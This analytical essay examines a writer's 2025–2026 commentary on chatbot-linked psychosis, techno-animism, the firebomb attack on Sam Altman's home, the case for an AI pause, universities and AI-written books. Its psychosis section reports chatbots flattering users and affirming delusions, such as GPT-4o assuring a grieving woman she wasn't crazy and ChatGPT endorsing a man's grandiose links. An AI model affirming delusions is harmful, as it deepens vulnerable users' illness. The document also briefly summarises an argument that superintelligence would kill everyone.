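By then newspapers were reporting on "LLM psychosis", also called AI or ChatGPT psychosis. This is a popular term rather than a diagnosis, and it refers to delusions that develop or worsen while someone is using a chatbot. Dee had written about "ChatGPT-induced spiritual psychosis" in June 2025, and she discussed the subject at length with Jeremy Fox, the therapist who had given her the phrase "courtship simulators".

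Dee thinks much of it is a failure to understand what a chatbot is. Fox reports in *Frictionless Tech, Faster Mental Breakdowns* that she compares it to someone with low media literacy meeting a barrage of TikToks for the first time. These users don't know that an LLM can be wrong, or that it may change its answer if asked whether it is sure. Suppose a writer asks whether a rival has plagiarised her. The model may invent a source, and a writer who doesn't know that models do this would take it as evidence for her grievance. Dee's remedy is to teach people how the tools work. She expects a class divide, because richer families can both limit their children's exposure and teach them to use the tools well.

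Fox agrees that the chatbot is rarely the origin of psychosis, which has a strong genetic component and known environmental triggers. He thinks technology mostly speeds up what is already there. He puts more weight on how easy it is to get a response. People who once had to wait until a friend was awake to talk about a worry can now get one answer after another within seconds.

A clinical case from the same year complicates the literacy explanation. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania who had worked extensively with LLMs and understood them well. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but it also listed his "digital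 footprints", told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her prescription stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. By then it was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The delusions returned three months after the first episode, following another stretch of poor sleep.

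Knowing how the machine worked did not protect her. One patient can't show what chatbots do in general, and this one had sleep loss, stimulants, grief and a self-described tendency to magical thinking, any of which might have mattered more. Pierre and colleagues make the same point, and name flattery by the chatbot and deification by the user as possible warning signs. Dee could also reply that the woman had used the underlying technology but had never used a chatbot before. That would be fair, but it would change the theory. Protection would then come from long experience of chatting, such as Dee's decade of role-play, and a school lesson on how language models predict words wouldn't provide it.

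Sun edited another account, by Anthony Tan, whose delusions grew out of academic work. ChatGPT endorsed every link he drew between neuroscience, game theory and indigenous knowledge until he felt essential to humanity's survival, and he too ended up in hospital. The trouble was that the chatbot constantly agreed with him and never got tired or sceptical. His friends got him to seek help. Dee, by contrast, told The Common Reader that she had never interviewed a fictoromantic who seemed to be in active psychosis. But people having a psychotic episode seldom sit for such interviews, and her remark concerned lovers of fictional characters, most of whom weren't using a chatbot to sustain a belief.

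Evidence from 2026 is broader but not clinical. Pasquarelli's research includes cases in which long use of a companion deepened confusion or fear, and others in which people benefited. It still gives no rate, so it can't establish whether chatbots cause new cases of psychosis or whether most of the people affected would have become ill anyway.

### Internet Overexposure Syndrome

Dee has a second explanation for strange behaviour online, which she set out in Comment magazine in March 2025. She calls it Internet Overexposure Syndrome and says heavy, unbroken internet use produces three patterns, named after the clinical conditions they resemble. The "autist" fixates and looks for patterns. The "schizotypal" links distantly related things into conspiracies. The "borderline" watches every social signal for signs of abandonment. She told Fox that these "aren't clinically significant, but they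 have the texture of these disorders". They are adaptations to a place that rewards them, and in Fox's interpretation the trouble starts when someone can't switch them off after closing the laptop.

Anyone who has spent time on a forum will recognise the types Dee describes, but "syndrome" implies more than a sketch of types. She has no measurements, and as with loneliness, causation may run the other way, since people who already fixate or fear abandonment may spend more time online. Using the names of real conditions for bad habits also blurs the distinction she wants to keep.

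It is also hard to reconcile with her view of LLM psychosis. If delusion comes from poor literacy, newcomers should be most at risk, but if it comes from overexposure, the risk should be highest for veterans, who know the tools best. Both could be true of different people, but Dee doesn't say how to tell the two cases apart. A newcomer needs to learn more about chatbots, while a veteran may need to stop using them for a while.

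### From "as if" to animism

While in hospital, Tan believed that every object around him was alive, from the rubbish in his room to a robotic therapy cat. Dee uses "techno-animism" to mean something much milder, treating technology as though it had a spirit or an inner life. Her early position was that technology has no literal soul but that people might do better to treat it as if it did. Someone can follow that advice without believing anything odd, much as sailors call a ship "she" and look after it.

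For a while she seemed to be moving away from this kind of language. In December 2025, on Reason's podcast episode *Did the Internet Break Our Sense of Reality?*, she compared the internet to fairyland or the astral plane, where people meet unusual beings and hope to come home sane. Her remedy was "internet realism", which means stepping out of fairyland and remembering that the internet is a tool.

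Five months later, she predicted that users would come to see the tool as alive. *The return of animism* (Dee, 2026), a Spectator column, starts from a batch of new books which argue that social media has taught people to see themselves as characters in a show. Dee thinks these are the last books of their kind, because the era of treating life on a screen as fake is ending. She writes that the objects on the other side of the screen "have started to seem like they ...".

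Dee relies on Victoria Nelson's *The Secret Life of Puppets* (2001). In Dee's summary, Nelson argues that Western culture officially gave up the belief that objects can hold spirit around the time of the scientific revolution, but never lost the appetite for it. The belief resurfaced in fantasy, horror and science fiction, most reliably in human-shaped things such as puppets, dolls, automata and eventually the replicants of *Blade Runner*. Dee herself adds that AI is the first technology good enough to satisfy that appetite at scale, which she says is why AI-generated people frighten us even when we know they are fake. She concludes that we are seeing the end of a 300-year-old "deal" in which the world is dead matter and only people think.

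The idea is attractive, and it explains why so many of her interviewees talked about communion and soul bonds, which the fandom comparison doesn't. But a history of novels and films can show only that artists kept returning to living dolls, not that the public secretly believed in them. The evidence about users suggests something smaller than a change of world view. Dee never thought Claude was sentient. Sara Megan Kay, who has had an AI husband since 2021, told Axios that most people like her know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes, such as warmth toward a chatbot one knows to be software. Alief would explain nearly everything in Dee's column without assuming that the Enlightenment is ending.

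Companies also encourage the response. Muldoon and Parke note that Nomi, a companion app, advertises "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". Some of what looks like an ancient hunger may be the result of ordinary marketing. Dee had asked who profits the previous summer, but she doesn't ask it here.

The column also makes the continuity argument harder to sustain. Nelson's thesis is itself a continuity argument, in which an old desire finds a new vessel. But Dee now writes that people's attachments "kept refusing to behave like attachments to fictions", whereas in Pirate Wires she had compared her attachment to Claude to being invested in a character in a book. If chatbots are the first vessel that works, their arrival did change something, and critics who called these relationships new were at least partly right.

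Dee didn't follow that thought in her later Spectator column on people in love with 2D characters. She returns to Akihiko Kondo and complains that the press treats his wedding to Hatsune Miku as a one-off oddity to gawk at. She answers that romantics "have fallen in love with fictional characters throughout history", in Japan and elsewhere. This is her older argument, and it works well for Kondo because he loves a character who has her own public following.

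## Columns on AI and its opponents, 2026

Dee was already writing columns for The Spectator's US edition when she appeared on Reason's podcast in December 2025. The Spectator lists about twenty by late November 2026. The early ones covered extreme self-improvement, a sea-monster meme, amateur detectives and women leaving the New Right. In April she began writing about people who resist technology. She had defended chatbot lovers against observers who found them ridiculous. She had less patience with technology's opponents, though by autumn she sounded a little like them.

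### The market for unplugging

*The arrogance of the tech-skeptics* (2026), in the 13 April issue, opens with the campaign to keep children off social media. Dee notes that about half of US states had some form of age check for social media or pornography, and that Australia had barred under-16s from social media. She is tired of the debate, in which she hears only "protect the children" and "Reefer Madness for iPads". She quickly moves on from it and never argues against age limits.

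Dee mainly criticises a culture that regards technology as dehumanising in itself. Her main example is Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental activist who converted to Orthodox Christianity. His bestseller *Against the Machine* (2025) argues that technology and capitalism are hollowing out civilisation. Dee likes Kingsnorth, and the book made her think about what technology had taken from her. But she thinks that anyone who calls the whole course of technology a spiritual catastrophe also dismisses the people it keeps alive. She cites the vaccination that ended smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century, along with eyeglasses, water filtration and MRI machines. She complains of a theory that "can't distinguish between a cochlear implant and a Neuralink chip".

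This argument works against a sweeping rejection of technology, but she quotes nobody whose rejection extends to eyeglasses. She prefers Ivan Illich, whose *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) led her to ask when a technology stops serving people and makes them serve it. Illich's test is useful because people can use it to accept some machines and reject others.

Dee also suspects that opposition to technology has become a product. Kingsnorth's followers sell newsletters, homesteaders sign brand partnerships on Instagram, and some speakers charge $30,000 to warn audiences about the market. The joke is funny, but whether people profit from the warnings has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. A doctor who charges for a lecture on the dangers of smoking is still right about them. The criticism also applies to Dee, whose newsletter advertises hundreds of paid subscribers.

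Dee recommends asking questions instead of adopting a lifestyle. She asks whether a tool makes her more capable or more dependent, and whether she chose it at all. These are good questions for an adult, but they don't help much with the age limits she began with, because a 12-year-old whose classmates all use the same app can't opt out without losing touch with them. Supporters of age limits can argue that this is why parents need a common rule, and Dee doesn't answer that argument.

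### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News.

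Nobody was hurt in the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home, and the accused man's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. By then a judge had set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). Ward said his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but that the defence was not pursuing it for now.

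Dee responded within days in her newsletter with *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*, then revised the piece for The Spectator's 27 April issue as *Fighting technology is futile* (2026). She had stated as fact in the newsletter that Moreno-Gama had thrown the bomb, but in the magazine she presented this as an accusation and added Ward's statement about his mental health.

### How a doomsday argument travels

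Dee starts by reporting what Moreno-Gama read and wrote. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He was active on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a network that campaigns for a worldwide moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. In December 2025 he posted there or elsewhere on Discord that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him. He also recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to his Instagram followers.

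Dee thinks such arguments change as they spread. In Berkeley's Rationalist community, which has debated AI catastrophe for years, apocalyptic talk is as ordinary as "a goth's white-powder foundation". A depressed 20-year-old with no prospects may read the same argument and conclude that particular people are about to destroy his future and that time is running out. Dee calls Moreno-Gama's writing "Yudkowsky with every caveat deleted". She compares this to leaving a loaded gun where a suicidal person can find it, and doesn't consider it radicalisation in the usual sense. She admits she sees no obvious fix.

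Her Tumblr essay also traced how ideas left the subculture where they developed, but it drew on many interviews. Here she relies on one man's posts, which don't fit her account well. She says the violent people are those who pick up an idea "second-hand", but this man posted on PauseAI's server and recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which puts him fairly close to the source. He may have ignored Yudkowsky and Soares's politics while staying close to their ideas.

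### Anti-modern grief and AI populism

Dee thinks the ideas mostly give people words for an older grief. She sees "a pulse of anti-modernity" in several attacks. One was the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, which she connects with efilism, the fringe belief that all sentient life should end because only that would end suffering. Another was a shooting in Indianapolis aimed at a politician who had supported a data centre. She also includes the shots fired near Altman's house two nights after the firebomb, although OpenAI said those shots had nothing to do with him. She believes the people behind such attacks are asking what to do when life has no meaning, and suspects that the Columbine and Sandy Hook killers were asking the same thing.

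Dee borrows the term "AI populism" from Jasmine Sun, who uses it for the hostility of people who see AI as an elite conspiracy against ordinary people. Dee calls it the best name for this hostility, but adds that the feeling is more diffuse than any ideology and older than the debate over AI. She sees AI populism as one symptom of the grief she describes.

Hopelessness may well explain why some young men become violent, but it doesn't explain why one would pick Altman's gate and another a fertility clinic. Their beliefs matter a great deal to that choice. Dee also applies her explanation, grief, to so many attackers, including every man who has ever "gone postal", that it's hard to imagine one who would count against it. The defence offers a narrower explanation, that Moreno-Gama was psychotic. Ward has an obvious reason to favour that account, though she also told the court that he began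 seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. If she is right, he may have needed treatment more than a sense of purpose.

Dee's amendment to Sun is also unfair to peaceful opponents of AI. A resident who fights a data centre because she fears for her electricity bill is raising a reasonable economic question. If her anger is a symptom of the same grief that produces bombers, people can diagnose it without answering her question. Dee probably doesn't intend this, since she says that more "economic sensitivity" might defuse some of the anger.

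She is more persuasive when she says that these subcultures "aren't organized cells". Efilist forums condemned the Palm Springs bombing, and PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama and said he had never been a formal member. Dee had watched efilists disown violent people several times before, so she did not dismiss such statements as damage control. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout. Even if she helped him, the attack would be the work of two people rather than a movement.

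Dee is less consistent about blame. She writes that "Yudkowsky didn't give birth to Moreno-Gama; the world as it is did", and then predicts that "the doomers" will produce more killers. Because the column is about a book on human extinction, most readers will take "the doomers" to mean its authors, though Dee may mean anyone without hope.

### What people can and cannot stop

Dee predicts that violence by opponents of technology will get worse but fail, because they are trying to prevent something that has mostly happened already. She cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would connect their brains to the cloud by the 2030s, and she argues that ordinary consumer technology has already given them "a second nervous system". She also repeats her older claim that technology is the real culture war. She concludes that people can change the terms on which progress arrives but can't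 stop it.

In the newsletter, Dee only briefly mentions the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, saying that their enemy was the factory owners and not the loom. In the magazine, she also mentions Brian Merchant's sympathetic history *Blood in the Machine* (2023) and says that the Luddites were cleverer than their reputation suggests, and that they lost. She writes that a better-organised movement aimed at owners "could have done better, and might still".

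That addition makes the column much less fatalistic than its title, because it allows that a political campaign could win. It also complicates her explanation that the violence fails because the attackers care too much about the technology itself. The list that prosecutors describe contained people who run AI companies, but no machines. By her own account, the Luddites also had the right enemy and still lost, so organisation seems to matter more here than the choice of target.

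### AI risk and the case for a pause

Dee never says how likely she thinks it is that AI will kill everyone. She fairly summarises Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that engineers don't know what is inside these systems and can't usefully inspect them, so they can't guarantee what a superintelligent one would want. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Dee calls this frightening "taken seriously" and then moves on. She doesn't argue, as a critic might, that researchers can already read parts of what goes on inside a model, or that not knowing what a machine wants falls well short of knowing that it will kill.

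Dee says most young Americans fear extinction less than a future in which everyone lives, their jobs disappear without explanation and "the billionaires have bunkers". She may be right, though she cites no survey. But their fears have no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

Supporters of a pause can also reply that Dee has the wrong technology in mind. Nobody had built superintelligence when she wrote, and a moratorium on frontier development could leave every existing phone, MRI machine and chatbot in use. Two weeks earlier she had criticised people who couldn't tell one technology from another, but in this column she treats AI as the latest in a series that includes agriculture, the alphabet and the printing press, as though anyone who objects to AI must object to them all.

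The failure of firebombs also doesn't count against a pause. By Dee's own account, PauseAI threw Moreno-Gama out, and he had ignored "every call for nonviolent political organization" from the writers he admired. Governments would have to impose a moratorium, and Dee gives no reason why they couldn't agree on one. They might not, because rival countries could cheat and the money at stake is enormous. But governments have held back particular technologies before, such as human reproductive cloning, so the history of the printing press can't settle whether they could pause AI.

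Dee also concedes a good deal in her conclusion. "You cannot stop where our species is going," she writes, "only how fast it gets there." A pause would slow it down, and for someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, another ten or twenty years to learn how to control such systems could make the difference between survival and extinction. Dee could still object to a moratorium with no end date, since that would amount to stopping, but her disagreement with more moderate supporters of a pause would then be about its length.

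### Smaller universities and screen-free schools

*Let AI eat the universities* (2026), Dee's June column, argues that American universities sell credentials, contacts and, "in some attenuated form", education. She thinks the credential no longer secures a job, and that ambitious people can now meet through group chats, hackathons and fellowships. She sees no moral failure in copying answers from a chatbot, because most coursework has no purpose for the students who do it.

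Dee doesn't expect AI to bring a Princeton seminar to everyone with a laptop. People made similar promises about the internet in 1995, and she says most people neither want nor need such a seminar. She hopes universities will become smaller, stranger, more expensive and better, like Oxford in 1890, where students read the classics and defended a weekly essay before a tutor. She admits this is elitist and that she wouldn't have wanted such an education herself.

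Her evidence is thin. She quotes a price of more than $70,000 a year, but that is for private institutions, and most American students attend public ones. She gives no figures on what graduates earn or how many find work. She also offers little to the majority who would no longer attend, beyond the example of a computer science graduate who learned more in four months of tinkering online than in four years of lectures. He may be typical of programmers, but a future nurse can't learn the job by tinkering online.

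In the second half, Dee writes that "somewhat to my own surprise" she has come round to schools without screens. She has reservations about Waldorf schools, but likes the idea of a child who can "sit with one thing at length" and whose school day includes handwriting, music and nature. Two months earlier she had mocked the market for unplugged living, in which private screen-free schools are among the more expensive products. She insists that she hasn't joined the panic, and her position is coherent, since she expects children to use AI but wants them to develop their attention first. In a later column, an interview with the poet Malcolm Guite, she recommends storytelling over the usual advice to log off as a way to recover that attention.

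She also wants children to learn how computers work, the way high-school auto-shop classes once taught students how engines and brakes fit together. She says schools now hand out locked-down Chromebooks and show YouTube, so Generation Z grew up surrounded by technology and learned almost nothing about it. Her family can teach most of this at home, so she wants a school to teach only the rest. Many families can't, and a child who attends a screen-free school and has nobody at home to explain computers would learn even less about them than the child with the Chromebook.

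### The classmate's novel

Later in 2026 Dee came across an AI-written book by someone she knew. *Why is my high-school classmate releasing an AI-generated novel?* begins on Facebook, where she meets people outside technology and media, whom she half-apologetically calls "normies". One of them, whom Dee calls Teresa, had published the book on Amazon. Dee writes that this made her reconsider some things. Her earlier remarks on AI writing had concerned professionals and fans, and Teresa was neither.

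Some figures suggest a trend beyond one classmate. FlowingData (2026) describes research by two business-school professors who collected data on 10 million books published on Amazon over five years. They found that monthly e-book releases had tripled, from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon said its own numbers showed less growth, but it wouldn't share them. The professors had expected AI to affect romance most but found that it affected nonfiction most, so Teresa's novel may not be typical. The total also doesn't show how many of the books AI wrote. In 2023 Dee had said that GPT was no threat to writers who sell themselves, but readers still have to find them, which is harder among three times as many new books.

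### Relief at an empty internet

In October 2026 a wave of AI-powered attacks hit the internet. *The internet breaks* (Smith, 2026) describes hackers using AI agents to break into systems faster than before while defenders rushed to repair flaws that AI had uncovered. Dee's column *What if the internet stopped?* probably responds to the same events. She imagines the attacks continuing until the internet "finally clears out like an abandoned mall", and says the thought brings her "great relief". She adds that she doesn't want anyone's bank account drained, or hospitals, grocery stores and the electrical grid put at risk.

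By autumn, Dee was enjoying the idea that the network might go away, and that AI, the newest piece of unstoppable progress, might empty it. This is more a mood than a proposal, and many people who spend their lives online will share it. But it is hard to reconcile with her April column, where she told opponents of technology that they were too late because the network was already part of them.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil was alarmed by the same possibility. O'Neil (2026), in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, argues that AI companies talk about extinction but fail to admit that they have built a tool capable of taking down the internet, "and with it our modern way of life". Dee concedes most of O'Neil's point in her caveat about banks and hospitals. Attackers can't be relied on to target social networks and spare hospitals, which depend on many of the same cables, cloud companies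 and software.
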